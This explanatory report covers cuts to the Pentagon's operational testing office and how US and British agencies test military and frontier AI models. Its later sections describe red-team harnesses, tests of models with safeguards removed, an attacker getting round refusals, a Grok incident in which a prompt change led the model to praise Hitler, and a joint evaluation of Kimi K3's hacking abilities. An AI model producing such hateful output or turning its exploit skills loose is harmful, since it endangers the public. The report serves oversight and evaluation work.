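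In return, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to the programs' raw test data and must evaluate the programs throughout their life cycles. This ongoing evaluation addresses the National Academies' criticism that the Pentagon's usual sequence of tests doesn't suit AI.

But the services decide what data to collect. Some of it will come from the developers' own testing, with independent checks only "if needed". In the drone gun example, the director could insist on 50 drones. On the new pathway, the director could report that ten drones were too few, but could not make the Army fly the other 40 before the test went ahead.

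## What has independent weapons testing achieved, and what did the 2025 cuts change?

DOT&E's legal powers are worth having only if operational tests reveal problems that earlier tests miss, and there is good reason to expect that they do. Developmental testing checks a weapon against its written requirements, so it can't show that the requirements left something out. The Defense Science Board found this problem in programs that rush equipment to troops within two years. These programs may combine systems from several military services without a complete set of requirements for the combination, and the gaps often emerge only when operational testers try to use the systems together.

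### What the tests have found

DOT&E's defenders cite its testing of the heavily armored trucks known as MRAPs as one success. During the surge of American troops into Afghanistan, roadside bombs caused 75 percent of US casualties. In an October letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, credit DOT&E with finding faults in the trucks that the Pentagon then fixed, which they say saved more than 2,000 lives. They cite an article by Michael Gilmore, a former director of DOT&E, for the faults, and a news story about Robert Gates, the defense secretary at the time, for the lives saved. That number probably reflects the decision to buy the trucks at all, and only some of it can be credited to testing.

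To test the F-35 fighter, the Navy, the Air Force and military intelligence centers developed a simulator with real cockpits. A few aircraft on an open range can't reproduce a fight against dense modern air defenses, and flying there can expose secret capabilities to adversaries. The developers checked the simulator by comparing flight tests with the same missions flown in it. The Air Force's operational test center accepted it for the F-35's initial operational test, and the Defense Science Board reports that it will also be used for training.

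Operational testing doesn't catch or prevent everything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) says DOT&E exists to prevent problems like that of the KC-46 refueling tanker, whose remote viewing system worked so poorly that it needed a substantial redesign. But that problem arose while DOT&E still had its full staff, so it shows the office's limits at least as well as its value.

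Much of the office's influence comes before or after a test. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told the magazine that test plans go through many drafts so that nothing important is left out. William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying in the Biden administration, called DOT&E "the hammer". If a service cuts corners, DOT&E can tell Congress, and the press covers its annual report. LaPlante's praise carries some weight because he was in charge of the programs the office criticized.

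None of this gives a success rate, which would require counting how many weapons DOT&E had judged ineffective or unsuitable, how many of those the services then fixed, and how many went to troops anyway. Warren and Norcross's two long letters defending the office include no such count, although it would have been the best evidence for their case.

### Does testing delay weapons?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing in June 2025 that the military services, combat commands and Joint Staff had identified a "logjam" in testing. Exchange Monitor's *Kelly pushes Hegseth on Golden Dome reality, cutting Pentagon testers* (2025) quotes him blaming "years and years of delays" on redundant decision-making.

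In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major weapons programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Program officials often tell GAO that problems discovered in testing keep them from going faster.

A delay attributed to testing can include both time spent fixing a defect that a test found and time spent waiting to test. Suppose a test shows that a missile's fins crack in flight. The manufacturer spends 14 months redesigning them, and the program then waits five months for a test range to become available. The program manager might report a 19-month delay "due to testing", but the fins would have cracked whether or not anyone tested them, so testing caused only the five-month wait.

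The Defense Science Board found many similar delays. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers often work one after another and hand over their results inefficiently. Sometimes the government's test team isn't ready to join an earlier test, or a range changes its schedule. Test facilities also had a backlog of about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction, which would take 65 years to clear at roughly $100 million a year. These delays are a real drawback of testing, but most of them call for more ranges and better-prepared testers, and a smaller oversight office would not fix them.

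The Board also found that too little testing had delayed some programs. Some hypersonic missile programs skipped step-by-step tests of components and went straight to flying complete missiles, and most of those flights failed. Programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast route for prototypes and new equipment, took similar risks and fell behind when problems surfaced later.

The argument that testing causes delays is strongest for software. Kessel Run, an Air Force program that writes software for planning air operations, released an update to one of its applications every 3.3 hours on average. Its staff told the Board that operational testers often judged the software against requirements that no longer matched what users wanted. The program sometimes released software before testing was complete, then fixed the bugs that users reported. This can work well for a planning tool but would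 be a bad way to test a missile's safety switch.

DOT&E rarely rejects a test plan outright, but negotiating the plans it approves may take time. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also run Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome".

Congress had asked the Defense Science Board whether a different structure would help. The Board considered merging oversight of operational and developmental testing, and putting both under the Pentagon's research chief. It concluded that neither change was likely to make testing faster and that both would sacrifice the independence of operational testing, so it recommended keeping the existing structure. The Board's study group was not entirely detached from the offices under review, since it had an executive secretary from the developmental testing office and an adviser from DOT&E.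 The group studied moving DOT&E but not shrinking it.

### The May 2025 order

Hegseth went ahead with deep cuts nine months after the Board's report. In a memo released on May 28, 2025, he ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* reports that the office had to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, led by one senior executive. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to the oversight role set out in law and place more trust in the services.

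Hegseth also ended all contractor support within seven days and put the total savings at more than $300 million a year. CBS News reported that the office had a budget of about $377 million and 118 civilians before the cut, so 88 would go. Even if each received $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting them would save only $22 million. More than nine-tenths of the savings therefore had to come from elsewhere, presumably mostly from contracts, so the headcount alone understates how much capacity the office lost.

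The Institute for Defense Analyses, DOT&E's main outside source of analysis, received notice that all its work for the office was over. Kendall said DOT&E's contractor engineers had skills that other parts of the Secretary's office lacked.

Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. A staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian posts, possibly because it counts different units. The cut was therefore somewhere between half and three-quarters of the staff, depending on the starting figure and on whether one counts service members. The unit-by-unit figures at least allow a consistent comparison over time:

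| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 posts it lost, and ten of those 15 were in space and cyber. Land warfare, which had been the largest unit, still had only five of its 19 posts.

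### What GAO found a year later

From January to June 2026, GAO reviewed the reorganization at the request of a Senate committee. It concluded that the staff cuts limited how many weapons DOT&E could oversee and how closely it could look at them.

The number of programs under oversight stayed between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. The staff cuts don't explain all of this drop. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reasons GAO found included completed testing, canceled programs, program mergers, and DOT&E decisions that oversight was no longer necessary.

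That last reason would allow a staff shortage to influence the list. The programs DOT&E dropped in August 2025 included the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which will replace some Black Hawk helicopters. According to Warren and Norcross, the Army was trying to speed up that program before completing its developmental or operational testing, so DOT&E can't have dropped it because testing was finished. They also complain that the Pentagon told Warren on August 5 that the list had 251 programs, then removed 94 two days later.

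Even with a shorter list of programs, each remaining employee had more to do. According to GAO, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025, then fell to just under four in January 2026. These averages include administrative posts and leave out the lost contractors, so they are only a rough guide to workload. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They described a particular gap in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and other contests over radar and radio signals.

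DOT&E also lost access to test data for about two months, despite the director's legal right to the department's records. The Institute for Defense Analyses ran the system that held the raw data, and its contract had stopped. Staff covering for departed colleagues had the most trouble, because they needed the old data to learn about unfamiliar programs. They also had less access to secure rooms for classified work. GAO raised the possibility of a government-run data repository, so that ending a contract could not interrupt access again.

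The reorganization also removed the office's senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. Lower-ranking staff took over their duties on top of their own. An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the old rank had put deputies "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. Lower-ranking staff may find it harder to get a general to repeat a test.

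Staff also worried about programs that had never been on the list. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. Staff told GAO that the services might use the middle-tier pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law doesn't explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these efforts, so GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring it.

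The changes brought some gains. GAO reports in its summary that they streamlined some processes, though it doesn't say there which processes. DOT&E also created a technical director's post and a unit for space and strategic warfare.

The staffing figures, the shorter list and the interrupted data access are solid evidence that the office can do less. GAO's warning that faulty weapons may reach troops rests more on statements from DOT&E's staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in showing that the cuts did harm. GAO identified a greater risk but did not confirm that the cuts had caused any faulty weapon to reach troops.

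### Was Golden Dome the reason?

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, which the administration priced at $175 billion. Two days after Hegseth's memo came out, Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) reported that DOT&E's plan to oversee Golden Dome had contributed to the cuts.

Several anonymous sources familiar with the decision told Defense News that Raymond O'Toole, the acting director, had written to senior leaders that Golden Dome would go on the oversight list. According to the sources, officials worried that this would slow the program and raise its cost, and took their concerns to the White House. One source said the office had heard that the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

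O'Toole had little choice if the cost estimate was even roughly right, because the law requires DOT&E to oversee programs that will spend more than $525 million on research and development, in 2020 dollars.

In June, Senator Mark Kelly asked Hegseth whether this was the reason for the cuts. Hegseth replied that the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome" and blamed years of delays. His answer leaves open whether Golden Dome was one of several concerns.

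Warren and Norcross later wrote that the cuts looked like retaliation, but their letter cited press reports, so it adds no independent evidence. Some facts point to other causes. Defense News' own sources described long-standing friction between the services and DOT&E, with Golden Dome as the final trigger. The president of the Institute for Defense Analyses told staff they had faced months of uncertainty before the order. The Pentagon also acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review that led to the cuts.

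Golden Dome plausibly affected the timing or depth of the cuts, given the sequence of events and the number of sources. But nobody has published O'Toole's memo or the internal review, and without such documents the claim of retaliation remains unproved.

### What former officials expected

Zacharias predicted that the reduced office would "unquestionably fail". Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law required, especially the annual report, which was 498 pages long for 2024. The office did produce the next annual report, but late.

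A former senior defense official told Defense One that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services run the tests and have their own strong testing organizations. Kendall thought that DOT&E's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense", but he also called it an honest broker that Congress would miss.

The point about the services is reasonable, since DOT&E mostly checks tests that others run. But Congress created the office because the services' leaders had overruled or ignored their own testers, and LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test center had the clout to get problems fixed on its own. In their 2026 letter, Warren and Norcross also refer to the services reducing their testing capacity. The former official told Defense One that a change in testing standards would be more worrying than a loss of staff. Seven months later,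 Congress let some programs, including many software programs, skip the usual initial operational test.

In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth made a broader case for accepting more risk, saying the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops who wait ten years for a new weapon are in danger in the meantime. But commanders can make that trade sensibly only if they know the weapon's faults, and fewer testers will probably find fewer of them.

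### Congress and the Pentagon respond

Some Republicans also had doubts. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in June 2025 that the cuts would effectively reverse congressional policy. Capaccio (2025) reported in *Senate Panel Wants Embattled Test Office To Evaluate Golden Dome* that a Republican-controlled Senate panel had directed DOT&E to oversee an assessment of the missile shield. The House's version of the spending bill had no similar provision.

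Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E. According to Capaccio, Congress also praised the office's value in preventing "catastrophic failure" in a nonbinding statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law. In the same statement, it told DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. DOT&E had not submitted the report as of May 2026, and in June it was still analyzing its staffing and workload.

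In the summer of 2026, DOT&E took its annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a military access card to see them. Amy Henninger, the director since March 2026, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defense official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

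AI does make it easier to assemble scattered facts, so the concern has some basis. But the old reports had been public for years, and anyone who wanted them could have copied them already. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found in mid-August that the files were still on the Pentagon's site with only the links removed, and it posted its own copies. Restricting access could still protect information in future reports, but it would also hide the faults they describe from taxpayers and outside experts.

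Warren and Norcross argue that the removal breaks the law. The passage they quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no controls on its distribution. The quoted words require only that Congress receive this version, but keeping it from the public would be hard to justify. The law protects the director's reports from interference by other officials, but it offers less protection when the director withdraws them.

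Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to answer 26 questions by August 26, including what analysis had produced the $300 million estimate and whether contractors had helped choose which programs to drop. Congress could use the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill to settle some of GAO's questions, such as the rank of the deputies. The bill was moving slowly, and on June 30 the House voted 224 to 198 against the rules for debating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

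### What nobody can know yet

Major programs take an average of 12 years to deliver, according to GAO, so one that began in 2025 would reach troops in about 2037. Weapons that were close to delivery when the cuts came will provide evidence of the cuts' effects sooner, but some faults appear only in unusual weather, after years of wear or against a capable enemy.

In the meantime, a drop in the number of faults DOT&E reports could be mistaken for better engineering. Suppose 20 of the weapons it oversees each year have a serious fault. If a well-staffed office finds 16 of them and an overstretched one finds eight, the number of reported faults halves, but eight more faulty weapons go to troops without a warning.

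A before-and-after comparison will also be hard to interpret because much else changed at about the same time. Hegseth reorganized weapons buying in November 2025, Congress changed the testing law in December, and DOT&E rehired some staff. Comparing the programs that left the oversight list with those that stayed would help, but some left because they had already finished testing, so they were less likely to have problems to begin with. A fairer comparison would match dropped and retained programs that were of the same type and at the same stage in May 2025, then track how they performed in service. For the dropped programs, most of that information would have to come from the military services that bought the weapons and the companies that built them.

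## Who tests the US military's AI systems?

Several Pentagon offices test military AI. One of them, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lost much of its staff in 2025, and many new software programs no longer need its approval before testing. Some of the other offices also have orders to get AI to the troops quickly.

### Why one final test doesn't suit AI

Traditional testing is meant for designs that eventually stop changing. Engineers finish a missile, testers fire a few dozen, and the results apply to thousands of identical missiles for years. If the missile works at 10,000 feet and at 20,000, testers can be fairly confident that it will work at 15,000.

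Neither assumption is safe for software that learns from data. The Pentagon's developmental test office explains why on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and testers have no theory for predicting what happens between the points they tested. Developers also keep updating these systems, which makes fixed configurations "a thing of the past".

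Most military models don't learn while in use, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). They stay the same until developers retrain them, but the conditions they work in can change. A model trained to find trucks in desert footage may miss them in snow, and testers who don't know its training data can't easily predict this.

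A test of the software alone can also mislead the buyer, because results depend on the people using it. Suppose analysts working alone find 80 of 100 vehicles, and the software alone finds 90. Together they might find only 85, because the analysts overrule some of the software's correct answers.

### A monthly update and a yearly test

Suppose the developer of this software updates it every month, and the military tests it every January. This January's version has no serious faults, and the testers report that in March. By then, the troops are using the March version.

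If each update has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of the next 11 updates does so is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 percent. If nobody notices until the following January, troops will spend an average of nearly three months of the year using a faulty version. An automatic check that catches four out of five such faults before release would cut the 43 percent chance to about 10 percent.

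The check must also compare each update with the January version, because comparing it only with the previous update can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the detection rate starts at 90 percent and every update lowers it by half a percentage point. On 1,000 test images, that is a difference of five images, which could easily be chance, so each update would look about as good as the one before. After 11 updates, the rate would have fallen to 84.5 percent.

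Automatic checks can't replace the yearly test, because stored images don't show whether tired analysts ignore the software's alerts. A sensible program would do both and hold an extra field test after a major change.

### Who is responsible for what?

The Pentagon has repeatedly reorganized its AI offices. In 2022 it set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under the research and engineering office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

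Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs research and engineering, took charge of more organizations in early 2026. *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon now also uses), puts him in charge of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the center that manages test resources. DIU buys commercial technology for the military.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered the whole government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office kept its mission and its leader, Cameron Stanley. The laws and manuals described below use the name CDAO.

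| Body | Job in testing AI | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Program offices | Give testers access to data and models, and plan monitoring after release | The service or agency buying the system |
| Service test agencies | Plan and run operational tests, and keep some test data hidden | Their military service |
| DOT&E | Writes the rules for operational testing and oversees selected programs | The Secretary of Defense |
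| Research and engineering office | Reviews developmental testing of major programs and publishes guidebooks | The Secretary of Defense |
| CDAO (now the Super Intelligence Office) | Supplies AI, writes guidance for testing it and leads work on a common assessment framework | The research and engineering office |
| DIU | Seeks a common system for testing contractors' models | The Secretary by law, but the research and engineering office directs its operations |

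Michael therefore supervises both CDAO, which has to deliver AI quickly, and the developmental test office, which has to find its faults. Mike Brown, a former director of DIU, saw a benefit in bringing the organizations together, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that having so many separate ones had become confusing. But a disagreement between CDAO and the developmental testers would now go to Michael, whom Hegseth has told to speed things up. DOT&E is the only central office in the table that doesn't also develop, buy or promote AI.

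### The Air Force study and what followed

The National Academies' 2023 study of Air Force AI found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had enough authority to change how the department tested AI. In 2022 the Air Force had given the commander of one of its test units a second job as chief of AI testing. The National Academies committee welcomed the appointment but thought the post too weak. It recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing, and giving that person the money and authority to make changes.

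The committee had in mind a precedent from the Air Force, which put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge after a 2015 study made a similar recommendation about experimentation. The group she set up was still operating years later.

The committee also criticized how the Pentagon writes requirements. The Pentagon can specify a missile's range and speed years in advance, but users of AI often discover what they need only by trying it. The committee warned that rigid requirements could even lead the Air Force to reject software for failing to meet a narrow specification when it had done better than expected.

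The Pentagon and Congress later addressed many of the technical problems the committee described. DOT&E issued a manual on AI in December 2024, the developmental test office published two guidebooks in 2025, and Congress ordered a department-wide assessment framework in December 2025. None of these measures creates the senior Air Force post the committee recommended.

### What the rules require

DOT&E's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) divides the data for an AI system into four sets. The developer trains the model on one set and adjusts its settings with another. The developer and testers share a third set so that they measure the model in the same way. Testers hide the fourth set from the developer. This set must resemble real operations and include unfamiliar examples, and the manual suggests adding to it over time.

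The program manager must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers should also help write the contract so that they can get the trained model and details of its training. As the customer, the military can ask developers for more than NIST does, which tests face recognition software without its source code.

Without such access, separation makes testing harder. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), which involved DOT&E, argues that many methods from AI research don't suit Pentagon programs, because different organizations build and test the systems.

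The manual also requires each program to decide in advance what will trigger new testing after troops start using the system. Testers must help detect when incoming data no longer resemble the model's training data, and support ways to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

One weakness is that the program manager, who usually wants the system to pass, has a say in who handles the test data. The manager and the testers together appoint a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the data and works with the testers to choose the hidden set.

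A bigger weakness is that the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, such as chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E planned to add both when test methods matured.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, such as undersea drones. With no operator to step in, designers, developers and testers bear more responsibility for safety. The guidebook therefore recommends testing the system throughout development and after the military accepts it, deliberately attacking it, and using software that keeps it within safe limits while it runs.

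The guidebook is mainly for independent government test teams, but it is advice, "not a directive". It also leaves out tools that help people make decisions but don't act physically, so neither the manual nor this guidebook covers a chatbot that helps an officer plan a supply convoy. An earlier guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more generally. The developmental test office says on its web page that it doesn't yet have formally approved policy on testing AI.

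### A common test system

In March 2026, DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a system that could test any contractor's AI. They called the project MYSTIC DEPOT and gave companies about two weeks to respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026).

An evaluation harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, scores the answers and reports the results. A standard connection lets testers run the same tasks on different companies' models. The agencies wanted the harness to test new models automatically as they came out, including on classified networks with no outside connection. It would also attack the models and simulate the poor communications that troops may face in combat.

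The agencies also wanted experts to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. In the announcement, which the defense writer Michael Peck quotes, DIU asked for "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors".

A harness like this would suit the monthly updates in the earlier example, since building the tests costs much more than rerunning them. It would also stop each company from choosing its own tests. But the agencies wanted contractors to develop the tests as well as the software. A contractor that also sells AI models, or builds products on another company's models, would have a reason to pick tasks that those models do well. The agencies asked for tests that resist gaming by the companies being tested, but they would also need to check the test writer for conflicts of interest.

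A good score on the harness wouldn't prove that a system works in the field. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance and recommends revising the measures as testers learn more.

### CDAO's two jobs

CDAO has put a lot of AI into use. According to its website, a project with US Special Operations Command developed new drone capabilities and trained operators to use them in 90 days. The office also supports the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project to find objects in drone footage, and GenAI.mil, a portal where military staff use commercial chatbots.

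CDAO also writes guidance on how to test AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from October 2026, describes CDAO as principally responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing its responsible use. CDAO officials told GAO that one division was responsible for speeding up adoption through rigorous testing and for reducing policy barriers.

There is a good case for combining these jobs. Few people in government understand both AI and military operations, and those who deploy AI see how it fails. Guidance from people who have never deployed it could be impractical. The National Academies committee concluded that AI requires much closer technical cooperation between designers, testers and users than traditional weapons do.

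CDAO is also independent of the companies that sell models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that CDAO coordinate tests led by the department, which would reduce the department's reliance on vendors' own evaluations.

The case against this arrangement is mainly about incentives. In a January strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth told CDAO to measure and report monthly how quickly its leading projects deployed AI. Future funding will depend largely on how much people use the AI and how much it helps their missions. The memo sets no similar measure for faults found before release, so a CDAO manager who delays a tool for another month of testing will look worse on the main measures.

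By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*), while the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI. GAO recommended that CDAO address the staff shortage and clarify who does what in the forum where officials settle problems with responsible AI.

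The National Academies committee wanted the Air Force's testing chief to be separate from the service's own data and AI officer. Its stated reason was that testing requires special expertise, not that testers should be independent, and it expected the two offices to work very closely together.

Congress has since given CDAO more authority over evaluation. Under the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the head of CDAO leads a team that must develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models. The law lists many members of the team, including the research and engineering office and the officials who buy weapons for each service. It does not list DOT&E, though the Secretary of Defense can add other offices.

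CDAO writing general test methods is probably less of a problem, as long as the methods are public and outsiders can criticize them. The conflict of interest is more serious when CDAO judges tools that it supplies, such as GenAI.mil. The law also makes CDAO the department's lead office for AI in business systems and its source of guidance on commercial models. A separate tester could use CDAO's methods to make the final assessment of CDAO's own tools. Publishing more would also help. After the office's new name and website appeared in November, experts urged it to share as much with the public as CDAO once had (Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

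### Commercial frontier models

In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Companies built these models for the general public, and the military buys access to them. Testers have to work with a product that the company has already built and keeps changing.

In a January memo, Hegseth told CDAO to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. That is enough time for automated tests but probably not for a realistic trial with troops. He listed testing among the "blockers" to faster adoption and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

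The memo also created a board under Michael that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't override DOT&E's powers under Title 10, but much of DOT&E's AI manual is department policy. Under the manual, only DOT&E can approve exceptions for the programs it oversees. It is unclear from the memo which office would prevail if the board wanted to waive a test that DOT&E wanted to keep.

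The assessment framework that Congress ordered is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A model released in December 2026 could reach military users almost a year before that later deadline. In their legal commentary *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the law does not define key terms or set a minimum level of performance.

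The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool with 40 users could be among the military's most dangerous systems and still be exempt from the required assessment. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems.

President Trump ordered both faster adoption and rigorous testing of AI in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. They had the same deadline to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could adopt new models quickly. The memorandum also called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and an updated policy on autonomous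 weapons.

Standard methods would make results easier to compare, but the public may never see them because the memorandum allows classified versions. The memorandum gives DOT&E no role and doesn't identify who could stop a model that fails.

One provision requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In the example of monthly updates, this would give testers a chance to check each material change before troops received it.

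Much depends on what counts as a material change. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the institute, cites an incident in which Grok praised Adolf Hitler, which she attributes to a change Grok's team made to the model's standing instructions. A few lines of text can therefore change a model's behavior without retraining, and a contract that mentions only new versions could fail to cover such a change. Khlaaf argues that independent checks of companies' claims have always been a core requirement for military systems and should apply to these models too.

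The Pentagon can have a stake in the results of its AI tests even when it is the buyer. In May 2026 it was testing models from OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic's. It had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that Michael expected rivals' new releases to match Anthropic's best models, though some experts thought Anthropic was far ahead. The tests may have been sound, but officials who have publicly committed to replacing a supplier have an interest in finding the replacements good enough. An evaluator outside their chain of command could have shown more convincingly whether they were.

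Tests by other agencies could fill some of the gaps, and Congress requires the new framework to include procedures for using them. A June 2026 executive order directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. Companies can also volunteer their models for review before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These tests could show the Pentagon that a model is dangerous, but they aren't designed to check whether it gives a supply officer the right fuel figures.

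## How do government institutes test frontier AI models?

Unlike the Pentagon, the civilian institutes that test frontier models usually aren't buying anything. In the United States and Britain, they can examine a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. The European Union's regulator has a legal right to examine models, but it couldn't enforce that right until August 2026.

### One American institute with three names

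The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests. They also did not cover the other frontier companies.

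In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new center as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had used the new name by October 12.

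The center's job has changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties, which include leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons, assessing foreign models, and representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. The center therefore looks for dangers in American models while helping to defend their developers abroad. This conflict of interest is milder than that of a developer testing its own product, but an alarming report on an American model could give foreign regulators an argument for the rules the center is supposed to oppose.

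On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let the government test models before and after release and do research with the companies. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

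Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure how well the models perform tasks they would normally refuse. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests to write an exploit and succeeds on the other five. The evaluator would record a success rate of 5 percent, but an attacker who got around the refusals might do far better.

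Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified facilities. NIST's announcement doesn't specify how long CAISI has access to a model, whether a company can object to a report, or what the company must do after a bad result.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is detailed enough for readers to follow most of the steps.

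The institutes first needed access to the model. Moonshot had released it on July 16 and planned to make it open-weight by July 27. In the meantime, the institutes had to work with Moonshot's hosting setup, so they ran only some of their tests. They didn't explain why the setup limited them, but it may have been because hidden test data may not stay hidden on a company's servers, a problem NIST faces with closed models.

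They then chose two tests. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model must turn each vulnerability into a working attack. The test measures how far it gets, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

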